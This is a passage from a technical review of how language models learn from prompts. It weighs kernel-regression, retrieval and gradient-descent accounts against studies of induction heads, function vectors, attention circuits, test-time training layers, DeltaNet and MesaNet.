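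The margin is too small to be strong evidence. For GPT-4o-mini with 10 examples, agreement averaged about 0.49 with the vote and 0.48 with logistic regression, and logistic regression was closer on two of the six datasets. The comparison also favoured the vote, because Narnoli and Surdeanu had picked the examples for their similarity to the test input using a neural network that captures meaning, while the logistic regression had only word statistics. On SST-2, GPT-4o-mini reached 92%, against 72% for the vote and 73% for logistic regression, so on that dataset it relied heavily on something that neither classifier could get from the examples.

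### How far do the older findings carry over?

Dai and colleagues and Deutch and colleagues tested models with at most 2.7 billion weights, and Shen and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion. The similarities they measured may not hold for much larger models, or for models trained further to follow instructions. Shen and colleagues found about the same gap between prompting and fine-tuning from 1.5 to 7 billion weights, but Zhou and colleagues found that the inverse frequency effect grew with size, so it is risky to assume that larger models would behave either the same or differently.

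The mathematical points apply to models of any size. Scaling the vectors before subtracting them can create similarity in any model. A forward pass in a newer transformer still can't use gradients from layers it hasn't reached. If a model's answers change with the order of the examples, its in-context learning is not equivalent to full-batch gradient descent on the whole network.

Shen and colleagues couldn't fit 512 examples in LLaMA's prompt, so they couldn't compare prompting with fine-tuning in the range where fine-tuning starts to work well. Models with longer context windows make that comparison possible.

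*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) also provides indirect evidence against the fine-tuning claim. It tries to make gradient descent on a language model act more like in-context learning, and notes that prompting often outperforms fine-tuning. This work would be unnecessary if an ordinary gradient step already had the same effect as a prompt.

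## Do pretrained language models perform kernel regression on their prompts?

Pretrained language models partly perform kernel regression on their prompts. When the answer is one of the labels in the prompt, they compare the test input with the examples and copy labels from those that match. Experimenters have confirmed this by altering the models' activations. But the comparison relies heavily on a classification made by earlier layers. For many tasks, the answer also isn't in the prompt. In those cases, the models seem to compress the examples into a representation of the task, which isn't kernel smoothing.

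### A theorem about ideal predictions

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the most direct case for the kernel account in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*. They asked what an ideal predictor would do with a prompt if all text came from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model produces text by moving between unobserved states, each of which determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state.

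In such a model, each text $x$ corresponds to a matrix that updates the probabilities of the hidden states as $x$ is read. Write its entries as one long list, $\phi(x)$, and let $\Sigma$ record how those entries vary together in the pretraining text. The kernel is

$$K(x, x') = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi(x')$$

The theorem concerns the Nadaraya-Watson formula with this kernel, applied to labels written as lists with a 1 in the label's position and zeros elsewhere. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its output differs from the ideal Bayesian prediction by no more than about

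$$\eta^2 \epsilon_\theta + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{4m}{\delta}}$$

where $n$ is the number of context examples, $m$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\eta$ limits how large $\phi(x)$ can be. Four times as many examples halve the second term. The first term doesn't shrink, because $\epsilon_\theta$ measures how much the task's texts differ from the pretraining text.

The proof reconstructs the test input from the examples by showing that the average of $K(x, x_i)\,\phi(x_i)$ over many examples approaches $\phi(x)$. Because the proof treats the probability of a label as linear in $\phi$, averaging the examples' labels with the same weights $K(x, x_i)$ gives the test input's label probabilities.

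Suppose that film reviews are favourable, neutral or unfavourable, equally often, and that $\phi(x) = (1, z)$ with $z$ equal to 1, 0 or −1. The kernel is then $1 + 1.5\,zz'$. A favourable test review has similarities of 2.5, 1 and −0.5 to the three kinds. If their chances of the label "positive" are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the prediction is

$$\frac{2.5 \cdot 0.9 + 1 \cdot 0.5 - 0.5 \cdot 0.1}{3} = 0.9$$

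which is right. It depends on the negative weight. An average that gave all three kinds positive weights would come out below 0.9.

Apart from a denominator that makes no difference in long prompts, the theorem's predictor is one preconditioned gradient step from zero on a model linear in $\phi$, with $\Sigma^{-1}$ as the preconditioner. It isn't strictly a smoother. Han and colleagues present kernel regression as an alternative to the gradient-descent accounts, but their formula fits both.

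The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The prompt's task must be in the pretraining mixture, and its examples must be drawn independently. A delimiter, such as a line break, must always signal a fresh start. The tasks must be different enough that each new example gives sufficient evidence against the wrong ones to outweigh how unusual the prompt's format is in ordinary text. Above all, the theorem describes an ideal Bayesian predictor, not a transformer.

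Han and colleagues draw what they call a "loose analogy" between kernel regression and attention, in which the labels correspond to attention's values and $\phi$ to its keys and queries. The analogy is loose because attention exponentiates the dot product, which rules out negative weights, and because earlier layers would have to compute $\phi$. They argue that a transformer is unlikely to do the exact calculation instead, since that means multiplying a chain of matrices whose length grows with the prompt. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a network could multiply the matrices in pairs, in parallel, and the number of rounds would then grow only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

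### Predicting the answer from one head's attention

Han and colleagues tested GPT-J on film reviews from SST-2. For each of the model's 448 attention heads, they weighted each context example by the highest attention value within it, then took a weighted vote among the examples' labels. The best head's vote matched the model's own prediction on 89.2% of the test inputs and the true label on 86.4%. The high scores came from a few heads in the middle layers.

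Those figures need a baseline, such as an unweighted vote or a randomly chosen head, and Han and colleagues report neither. An unweighted vote ignores the test input, and SST-2 has about as many positive reviews as negative ones, so it would match the true label about half the time. It could match the model more often if the model leans towards labels that are frequent in the prompt. But if the model is right 89.6% of the time, as the paper states, a vote that is right half the time can agree with it on at most about 60% of inputs. (A table in the same paper gives the model's accuracy as 80.5%, which would raise the limit to about 70%.)

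Picking the best of 448 heads doesn't explain the result either, because if every head's predictions on the 872 validation reviews were random, the best head would score only about 55%. The best head's attention therefore carries information about the right answer.

The results on other datasets are less convincing. A single head chosen for all six tasks matched the model on 81.7% of SST-2 inputs, but on only 64.2% for irony in tweets and 62.2% for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another. Some of the numbers also look wrong. The results for hateful and offensive tweets are identical to three decimals, and in a separate comparison, kernel regression on one head's features reached 97.4% accuracy on MNLI, while the model reached 38.3%.

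Han and colleagues also tried kernel regression with two standard sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a vector representing its meaning. These scored 50.3% and 52.3% on SST-2, close to chance, so comparing examples by general meaning isn't enough. The heads whose votes did well tended to attend to examples for which the model, given only the text, would predict similar next tokens, though the correlation was not high. This suggests that the model has largely classified the reviews before the vote, and that the head matches reviews of the same class. The averaging would then add little beyond the right word for the class.

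The kernel account does explain some known facts about prompting:

- Examples similar to the test input help, because they act like a narrower bandwidth.
- Changing the set of labels changes the answers, because the model votes among the labels it is shown.
- Examples unlike the pretraining text do worse, which corresponds to the mismatch term in the theorem.

Han and colleagues concede that kernel regression doesn't explain why the order of the examples matters. Full-batch gradient descent doesn't explain this either. Kernel regression also doesn't explain why models often do well even when the examples have random labels, since a vote among random labels should be no better than chance. They suggest that the model also relies on other cues in the text. The version published in 2025 has a more modest title, *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective*.

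### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the head raises the probability of "Potter". It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the previous token to each token's representation. The key at "Potter" then encodes "comes after Harry", which the query from the second "Harry" can match.

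This is clearly retrieval, and it doesn't fit a model to the examples. In kernel smoothing terms, the preceding tokens are the inputs, the following tokens are the labels, and the bandwidth is so small that only exact matches count.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads drive in-context learning. In the small attention-only models it studied, in-context learning was much stronger with two layers than with one, and an induction head needs two layers. Removing most other kinds of head seemed to improve in-context learning.

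But that work measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) showed that this ability differs from learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt disabled attention heads in 12 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, by replacing each head's output with its average. Removing induction heads hurt the 500th-token measure more than removing another group, called function vector heads, in all but the smallest models. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples more than removing induction heads did.

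Induction heads and function vector heads overlap in their behaviour, which had misled earlier researchers. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads.

### Compressing the examples into a task

A function vector is a summary of a task that researchers can extract from one set of prompts and insert into another. Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, such as giving antonyms. They then shuffled the labels in new prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the heads' outputs with their averages, one head at a time. They defined function vector heads as those that did most to restore the right answer. Inserting the sum of the average outputs of the top 2% of heads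 into the model recovered most of the lost accuracy in most of the models.

This method somewhat favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers to prompts with examples, but selected induction heads for their attention patterns on random tokens. Testing the removals on tasks they hadn't used to select the heads makes the comparison fairer.

The retrieval description doesn't easily explain function vectors. A function vector comes from other prompts and makes the model perform the task even when the examples in the current prompt are useless, so the model can't be averaging their labels. Label averaging also can't explain some tasks. In the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", the answer "dog" is not among the labels, so no weighting of "house" and "cat" produces it.

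The learning description fits better, since a function vector, like fitted weights, is a compact summary that applies to any test input. But the model may have recognised a familiar task instead of fitting a new one, as some regression-trained transformers do when trained on only a few tasks. For factual tasks it must rely on what it learned in pretraining, because a prompt that pairs twelve countries with their capitals contains no information about the capital of a thirteenth.

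The two kinds of head may also be linked. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, but none became induction heads later. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning retrieval first helps models develop the more effective mechanism.

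Tang, Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-3-8B in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), using 34 factual relations, such as country and capital. They gave the model prompts of 12 examples, in a clean version and a corrupted one that no longer showed a consistent relation. They then copied the layer 30 activations at the last token from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how often the model answered correctly.

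| Activations copied from the clean run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% |
| 73 selected dimensions | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% |

The clean prompts gave 66.0%, so fewer than 2% of the dimensions recovered 78.8% of the drop. In another test, copying the selected dimensions from a prompt about a different relation made the model answer according to that relation 58.8% of the time. Copying the same number of random dimensions did so only 2.3% of the time, about the same as no intervention.

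These results show that a small part of the activations controls the answer, but not that this part represents the task. Tang and colleagues selected the dimensions by how strongly they varied with the target outputs, and layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model. By then the activations could contain the answer itself, whether the model had found it by retrieval or by fitting. Tang and colleagues derive their hypothesis from ridge regression, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model performs it. They also say they haven't recovered the full circuit.

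### Cutting and swapping connections

Interventions give stronger support for retrieval on classification tasks, where the answer does appear among the labels. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3 and Falcon models on six datasets and divided the process into three steps. The model first encodes each text in the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". It then copies each example's encoding into the label's token. Finally, the test input's last token attends to label tokens with similar encodings and copies their contents.

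To test the last step, Cho and colleagues blocked attention from the test input's last token to the labels in Llama 3 8B. The model's accuracy was 68.6% with four examples and 50.7% with none. Blocking these connections in every layer lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, while blocking the same number of unrelated connections made almost no difference. By this measure, direct retrieval of labels accounts for a little over half of the accuracy gained from the examples. They attribute the rest to parallel routes. One is that the examples also help the model encode the test input, so the measure of similarity changes with the context.

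The retrieval is also imprecise. More than half of the heads that attended strongly to the labels did not favour the correct ones, and most heads copied label information almost at random. Cho and colleagues use this to explain why models are biased towards labels that appear often in the prompt. The few accurate heads compare encodings along particular directions, some of them task-specific.

Cho and colleagues reject kernel regression on the grounds that it doesn't explain why later examples have more influence. They propose instead that texts at nearby positions get similar encodings, so the examples closest to the test input receive more attention. But that is still a kernel smoother, with a kernel that takes position into account, so their objection applies only to kernels that compare the texts alone.

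They also offer an explanation for the tolerance of wrong labels. In a label's token, the features of the text that agree with the label become stronger and those that contradict it become weaker, so a mislabelled example matches any input less distinctly. Strictly, this means an example's label affects its weight, which a fixed kernel doesn't allow.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) later traced the route in more detail in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using two-class tasks with up to twelve examples. Some tasks used invented words as labels. The researchers built pairs of prompts that differed only in one sentence, one label or the test input. They then copied activations from one prompt to the other, one attention head or group of heads at a time, to find which heads carried the difference. They confirmed each set of heads on new prompts.

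In experiments with invented labels, the model stored its examples as keys and values within the prompt. About twenty heads in the middle layers read each example's sentence and write its class onto the label's token, where it serves as the key. Other heads use these keys to find the label that goes with the test input's class. This is strong evidence that the model retrieves labels from the prompt, because it can't know from pretraining which invented word goes with which class.

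These heads can also decline to answer, unlike a Nadaraya-Watson smoother, which always returns an average. Attention has to go somewhere, and what the heads don't spend on the examples goes to the first token of the prompt, called the attention sink. If the sink has score $s_0$ and contributes roughly nothing, the output is about

$$\frac{\sum_i y_i \exp(s_i)}{\exp(s_0) + \sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

which is close to zero when no example matches well.

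The keys hold class information, which agrees with the pattern in Han and colleagues' experiment. Cho and colleagues found that a simple classifier could already identify the right class from layer 34 of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers with 84.3% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for the full model's answers. However, the classifier was trained on 256 labelled samples, while the model had only four examples. Kernel regression is therefore a better description of how these models assign a label than of how they process the input.

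### A model with the smoother built in

Engineers can also design a model to perform kernel regression. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) did this with TabICL, a transformer for tabular data that reads a table's labelled rows as context examples and predicts the labels of new rows in one forward pass. Normally a small MLP produces TabICL's final prediction. Miftachov and colleagues replaced the MLP with a Nadaraya-Watson average of the context labels and trained the resulting model, KernelICL, further on synthetic tables.

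They compared the versions on 55 datasets with two classes each:

| Model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| TabICL, 32 predictions averaged | 83.33% |
| TabICL, single prediction | 83.05% |
| TabICL with an MLP, same further training | 82.91% |
| KernelICL, exponential dot-product kernel | 82.88% |
| KernelICL, Gaussian kernel | 82.87% |
| KernelICL, vote among nearest neighbours | 82.79% |

The third row is the fairest comparison, and relative to it, using the kernel lowers the score by at most 0.12 percentage points. None of the differences between KernelICL and TabICL were statistically significant.

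In return, users can see how much each row contributed to a prediction. That helps only if a few rows have most of the weight, and usually they don't. With the Gaussian kernel, the weights were as spread out as if 29% of the rows counted equally and the rest not at all. Using only five neighbours solves this but lowers accuracy to 81.28%. The model must also process the context rows a second time, as if they were test inputs, so that it can compare all rows in the same way. For large tables, this nearly doubles the encoding time.

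KernelICL shows that a last layer that averages labels is good enough, but not that the whole model is a smoother. Its transformer uses the context labels to compute the similarities, so changing one row's label can change the weights of all the others. The earlier layers could fit a logistic regression and treat rows as similar when their fitted probabilities are close. The prediction would then depend on the fitted regression, even though the last layer only averages labels.

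KernelICL's accuracy comes mostly from its learned similarity. On a diabetes dataset, choosing five neighbours by KernelICL's similarities and taking their vote classified 75.3% of patients correctly, compared with 68.8% when using plain distances between the original measurements. KernelICL's neighbours were much closer to the patient in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors, and further away in less relevant measurements such as skin thickness.

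A later version, *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning* (2026), limits the claim to "prediction-layer inspectability". In one example, the model wrongly classified a 67-year-old patient as diabetic. The three closest patients in the context all had diabetes and nearly the same glucose level. A doctor can therefore see which cases led to the error, but not how the earlier layers came to treat them as similar.

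## What happens when a layer is built to run gradient descent?

A layer built to run gradient descent does run it, but the model can sometimes perform well even when the descent fails to lower the layer's loss. In 2026, researchers retrained such layers with the sign of the gradient reversed, so that each update raised the loss, and the models did about as well as before. The rest of the network could cancel the reversal because the loss had no error term. In layers that do correct errors, the sign matters, and solving the fitting problem more accurately often improves the model.

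When a layer is built to run gradient descent, the algorithm is in the code, so researchers can change one part of it and measure the effect. With an ordinary transformer, they have to infer the algorithm from the model's behaviour.

### How a test-time training layer works

A test-time training layer takes the place of attention in a network. Yu Sun and colleagues introduced the kind discussed here in 2024. The layer contains a small inner model $f_W$, which can be a single matrix or a small neural network, and its inner weights $W$ change while the layer reads. For each token, the layer goes through four steps:

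1. It multiplies the token's vector by three trained matrices to get a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$, as attention does.
2. It feeds the key to the inner model and compares the result with the value, usually by the squared error $\frac{1}{2}\lVert f_W(k_t) - v_t\rVert^2$.
3. It changes $W$ by one gradient step on that loss.
4. It feeds the query to the updated inner model and outputs $f_{W_t}(q_t)$.

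For a new sequence, $W$ goes back to its starting value.

There are therefore two training loops. The inner loop runs whenever the model reads something. The outer loop is ordinary training, which happens once and minimises the whole network's prediction error. As *ParaTTT* (2026) explains, the outer loop trains the projections, gates and learning rates that define the inner problem by passing gradients back through the inner updates. The network makes its own keys and values, so nobody has to supply labels for the inner model. Outer training shapes these keys and values to improve the final prediction, and a low inner loss is useful only if it helps that prediction.

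Updating after every token is slow because each step has to wait for the one before. Most implementations instead take one step per chunk of tokens, computing all the gradients in a chunk with the inner weights from the start of that chunk. With a chunk size of 16, a text of 2,048 tokens takes 128 steps. Larger chunks are faster but approximate token-by-token learning less closely.

### DeltaNet's update is one gradient step

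If the inner model is a single matrix $M$, the loss on the newest pair is $\frac{1}{2}\lVert M k_t - v_t\rVert^2$. Its gradient with respect to $M$ is $(M k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$. One step with learning rate $\beta_t$, starting from the previous matrix, gives

$$M_t = M_{t-1} \;-\; \underbrace{\beta_t\,(M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top}_{\text{erase}} \;+\; \underbrace{\beta_t\, v_t k_t^\top}_{\text{write}}$$

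This is the delta rule, and a layer that uses it is a DeltaNet. The layer erases part of what the matrix returned for this key, then writes the new value.

Linear attention adds each new key-value product to its state without removing old ones. Suppose the key $(1, 0)$ appears first with the value 4 and later with the value 1. Linear attention adds the two products and returns 5 for that key. DeltaNet with $\beta = 1$ returns 4 after the first pair and 1 after the second, because the new value replaces the old one. With $\beta = 0.5$ it returns 2 and then 1.5, and more repetitions of the second pair would bring the result close to 1.

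Adding up the products is also gradient descent, but the loss is the negative dot product, which has no error term. The layer therefore takes the same step whether the matrix already returns the right value or a badly wrong one.

### Test-time regression

Wang and colleagues put these layers, and ordinary attention, into one framework, which they call test-time regression. At each token, a layer finds a function $m_t$ that approximately minimises

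$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \gamma_i\, \lVert v_i - m(k_i)\rVert^2$$

and then outputs $m_t(q_t)$. A designer has three choices to make: the class of functions to search, the weights $\gamma_i$ on the pairs, and the method of minimising. The last column of this table applies each layer to the two-example problem from the earlier sections, where the true value is −1:

| Layer | Functions | Weights on the pairs | Optimiser | Prediction |
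|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Linear | Equal | One gradient step on all pairs, from zero | 0.5 |
| DeltaNet | Linear | Equal | One gradient step per pair, in order | 0.5 |
| Mesa layer | Linear | Equal, or fading with age | Exact solution | −1 |
| Softmax attention | Constant | Similarity to the query | Exact solution | 1.54 |

The two gradient methods use a step size of 0.5, and the mesa layer uses no penalty. Linear attention and DeltaNet give the same prediction here only by chance, since DeltaNet's prediction depends on the order of the examples.

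Wang and colleagues call fitting the function "memorization" and using it "retrieval". In their framework, every layer first fits a function and then uses it, so the learning and retrieval descriptions are compatible. Softmax attention fits a new constant for each query, so it has to keep all the pairs.

Unlike least squares, linear attention leaves out the inverse of $\sum_i k_i k_i^\top$, which is harmless only when the keys are orthogonal and have length one. Wang and colleagues tested several layers, with no trained weights, on an artificial sequence whose behaviour changed a quarter of the way through. Linear attention had the highest error. Exact least squares with equal weights couldn't adjust because it kept fitting the old data too. Softmax attention adjusted quickly because the old keys no longer resembled the new queries. Using a better optimiser therefore doesn't remove the need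 to weight the pairs sensibly.

Other designers have used the framework to build new layers. *Switching Linear Attention* replaces the single linear model with several, and the layer chooses among them partly by how well each has been predicting.

Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026) proved in *Preconditioned DeltaNet* that linear attention and DeltaNet give the same output for every query if both use the perfect preconditioner. For linear attention, which adds each example to a running sum, that means multiplying the query by the inverse of $\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$ before reading. For DeltaNet, which corrects an error at every step, it means multiplying each key by the current inverse, suitably scaled, before writing. In the two-example problem with a ridge penalty of 1, preconditioned DeltaNet's weights go from zero to $(0.5, 0)$ and then to $(1, 1)$, the same ridge solution that the Sherman–Morrison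 example reached from the plain sum.

### Reversing the gradient

Liu and colleagues set out to test whether test-time training layers work by storing values under keys and retrieving them later. They used two published designs. LaCT updates a small gated network in large chunks, and they tested it on language and on drawing a scene from a new angle. ViTTT classifies images. They made two changes:

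| Version | Perplexity on text (lower is better) | Quality of new views, in decibels (higher is better) | Image classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys used in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The language models had 760 million weights and trained on 100 billion tokens.

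For the second row, Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch with the gradient's sign reversed throughout. Neither this change nor the one in the third row had much effect. Reversing the sign should have ruined the layer if it works by learning to map keys to values, because every inner update made the fit worse. The change in the third row should have done serious damage if the layer works by looking values up with a query.

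They reported two further anomalies. In trained models, taking more inner gradient steps per update lowered the inner loss but worsened results on both text and new views. In a trained LaCT model, the queries and keys lay in clearly different regions of the vector space, although the inner model had trained only on keys. Liu and colleagues concluded that these layers don't memorise anything at test time and are better described as learned linear attention.

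Their theorem covers any inner model that ends in a matrix without a bias term. Write it as $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for all the earlier inner layers. A gradient step changes $W$ by $g\,\phi(k)^\top$, where $g$ is minus the learning rate times the derivative of the loss with respect to the inner model's output. After $t$ tokens, the layer's output is therefore

$$o_t = W_0\,\phi_t(q_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{t} g_i\,\big(\phi_{i-1}(k_i)\cdot \phi_t(q_t)\big)$$

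The subscripts on $\phi$ count the updates made so far. The sum has the form of linear attention, with transformed keys and queries and with $g_i$ as the values. This is the dual form again, applied to the last layer of the inner model. The form holds for any loss, so it doesn't by itself show that the layer isn't learning. With squared error, $g_i = \eta\,(v_i - f(k_i))$, and computing each error requires all the earlier updates. With the dot-product loss, $g_i = \eta v_i$.

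LaCT and ViTTT both use the dot-product loss, which explains the second row of the table. Gradient ascent writes $-\eta v_i$ where descent writes $\eta v_i$. The value comes from a trained matrix, so outer training can multiply that matrix by −1, and the two minus signs cancel. This also works for the earlier inner layers, because changing the sign of the value changes the sign of the whole loss. So for every model that uses descent, there is one that uses ascent and gives the same outputs. If the value matrix starts from random numbers that are as likely to be positive as negative, and the values are used nowhere else, the two training runs also match except for the sign of the value matrix.

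Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, a direct reply to Liu and colleagues, proves a related symmetry that leaves the values alone. It reverses the starting weights of the inner model's last layer and the matrix that reads the layer's output. Hu concludes that similar scores after retraining can't show that the layer has no memory. An ascent model may simply store each value with the wrong sign and correct it on the way out. (In the ViTTT code that Hu inspected, the ascent option reverses only one of the layer's two components and leaves the other on descent.)

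The result of replacing queries with keys is also weaker evidence against retrieval by similarity than it seems. Classical kernel regression passes the test input and the examples through the same feature map, so a layer that reads with a key is closer to it than one that reads with a separate query. The result does count against the idea that the layer needs a special signal to specify what to look for. Retrieval also doesn't require queries and keys to lie in the same region, since ordinary attention produces them with different matrices and only their dot products matter.

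Liu and colleagues attribute the harm from extra inner steps to a mismatch with training. In their account, the outer network learned to work with the inner weights produced by a certain number of steps, and taking more steps changes those weights. That explanation is plausible, but it would apply equally to a layer that does store key-value pairs.

### What the reduction to linear attention cost

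If these layers are only linear attention, removing their extra machinery should do no harm. Liu and colleagues removed it from the language model one piece at a time:

| Version, each simpler than the one above | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original LaCT | 16.43 |
| Update only the last inner layer | 15.93 |
| Remove weight normalisation | 16.31 |
| Replace the inner network with one matrix | 16.23 |
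| Remove the separate learning rate for each token | 16.12 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 |
| Remove gradient orthogonalisation | 16.80 |

The last version is plain linear attention. It is 0.87 worse than the best version but only 0.37 worse than the original. Liu and colleagues give the 0.87 figure in their introduction. On image classification, the fully reduced model scored 79.54%, slightly better than the original.

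Most of the components were unnecessary, including the deeper inner network, which was meant to memorise more. The only one that clearly helped the language model was orthogonalisation, a better way of taking a gradient step. Removing it alone raised perplexity by 0.83. Orthogonalisation comes from Muon, an optimiser for ordinary training. It makes an update equally strong in every direction, which stops the directions that many tokens share from dominating.

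Orthogonalisation also breaks the equivalence with linear attention. Liu and colleagues' derivation for LaCT moves the orthogonalisation inside the sum over tokens, but orthogonalising a sum is different from summing orthogonalised terms. For a single number, the operation keeps only the sign, so 3 and −1 give 1 if the layer adds them before orthogonalising and 0 if it adds them after. Only the last version in the table is linear attention in the strict sense.

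Because the reduced layer updates only the last inner matrix and skips the normalisation, it can process a sequence in parallel, which made it up to four times faster at inference.

Liu and colleagues limit their claims to layers whose inner loss ties keys to values. Neither their theorem nor their experiments cover designs that use the final task's loss in the inner loop.

### Layers that correct errors

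With squared error, changing a sign elsewhere cannot cancel gradient ascent. For example, a layer whose matrix starts at zero might see the same pair repeatedly, with a key of length one, the value 4 and $\beta = 0.5$. Under descent, the matrix returns 2, then 3, then 3.5, and settles at 4. If the layer uses ascent and the value's sign is reversed, the matrix returns 2, then 5, then 9.5, and keeps growing, because the update amplifies the old prediction instead of shrinking it.

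Hu tested this on released models that use squared error. The loss in these models has a complication. They normalise the inner model's output $y$ before comparing it with the target, and

$$\lVert y - v\rVert^2 = \lVert y\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2\, y\cdot v$$

If normalisation fixes the length of $y$, only the dot product can change, and the error term disappears again. Hu shows that this is almost exactly true when outer training begins. Outer training then scales the entries of $y$ by different amounts, which brings the error term back. In three trained models, the part of the gradient that came from the prediction was on average 25% to 32% as long as the whole gradient.

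Hu then altered two of the trained models and measured their perplexity on *War and Peace*:

| Change to the inner update | 760 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Remove the part that comes from the prediction | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Make no updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Use gradient ascent | 2,596 | 1,530 |

The models depend heavily on writing to their inner weights and only slightly on correcting errors as they write. This counts against describing the process as learning, since error correction is what distinguishes fitting data from adding it up. But the comparison isn't clean, because even without the prediction, the update still depends on the current inner weights through the normalisation. The test also used a single novel, which may have been in the training data, and didn't measure the effect on passages where a later fact contradicts an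 earlier one, where error correction should matter most.

The last row shows that the sign matters in a finished model, but Hu didn't retrain these models, so the result doesn't answer Liu and colleagues' question. To address it, Hu trained a small eight-class classifier from scratch, using plain squared error. Over three runs, it reached 79.5% accuracy with descent and 70.4% with ascent, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Outer training can therefore make good use of even an inner loop that pushes its predictions the wrong way, though it didn't make up the whole difference. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on a large language model with this loss.

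### Does a better fit make a better model?

The learning description predicts that a layer should work better if it solves its fitting problem more accurately. The mesa layer is the most direct test. It keeps two running sums, $G = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ and $H = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$, in which older pairs gradually fade, and outputs

$$G\,(H + \Lambda)^{-1} q$$

where $\Lambda$ is a ridge penalty. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, find $(H + \Lambda)^{-1}q$ with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate solution at each step. With no steps at all, the query stays as it is and the layer is linear attention with fading.

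They trained models with a billion weights that differed only in this layer. Three of the layers let old pairs fade but solve the regression to different degrees:

| Layer | How it solves the regression | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Recall of facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | One step on all pairs | 11.77 | 39.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | One step per pair | 11.58 | 39.5% |
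| Mesa layer | 30 conjugate gradient steps | 11.49 | 41.8% |

Layers that fit the linear model more closely also predicted text slightly better. An ordinary transformer, which keeps every pair, scored 52.3% on recall, so keeping the pairs helped far more with that task than fitting a linear model perfectly.

When von Oswald and colleagues cut the number of solver steps in a trained model, its predictions got worse, especially late in the text. That could be due to a mismatch between the number of steps used in training and afterward, which Liu and colleagues found in the other direction. But models trained with fewer steps also did worse, which a mismatch can't explain. When the solver stopped as soon as its answer was accurate enough, it took about 9 steps on average, and the model did as well as with 30. This layer's performance depends on how close it gets to the solution, as expected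 under the learning description.

Improvements to the optimiser that take less compute also help. Tumma and colleagues gave DeltaNet an approximate preconditioner, which scales each entry of the key separately. In models with 340 million weights, this raised average accuracy on five tasks that involve finding information in a text from 22.6% to 23.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed the same. In models with a billion weights, the same change to Gated DeltaNet raised accuracy from 33.9% to 35.0%. In *OSDN*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust a similar preconditioner while the model reads and report 32% better recall than DeltaNet.

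Some related results are harder to interpret. *SWGDN* blends neighbouring tokens before they reach the layer. Consecutive updates then use similar pairs, which is somewhat like taking several gradient steps on the same pair. Blending only the keys and values raised average accuracy at finding a planted fact in a long text from 35.0% to 44.9%. But the blending also changes what the layer stores, and that alone might explain the gain. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) uses exact least squares to carry information between a network's layers rather than between tokens. Its models had lower perplexity than standard transformers, but the accuracy of the solution was not the only difference between them.

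Evidence on whether more inner steps help is mixed. In *MemDLM* (2026), increasing the steps in one stage of the inner loop from two to three to four kept lowering the training loss, but the score on a test of reasoning over long texts fell from 0.684 to 0.644 to 0.590. In *GradMem* (2026), which writes a text into a small memory by gradient descent, more steps lowered the inner loss and raised accuracy on questions about the text. Nearly all of the drop in inner loss came from the values, which the questions asked for, rather than the keys.

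## When does an exact mathematical equivalence say anything about how a model works?

An exact equivalence can show how a trained model works only if it holds for some weights and not others. One that holds for all weights also holds for an untrained model, so it can't show what training produced. Several well-known equivalences between in-context learning and gradient descent hold for all weights. Claims about particular weights are more informative, but testing them properly requires examining and altering the model's internals. Since 2025, several groups have shown that wrong explanations can pass even these tests.

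### A prompt as a change of weights

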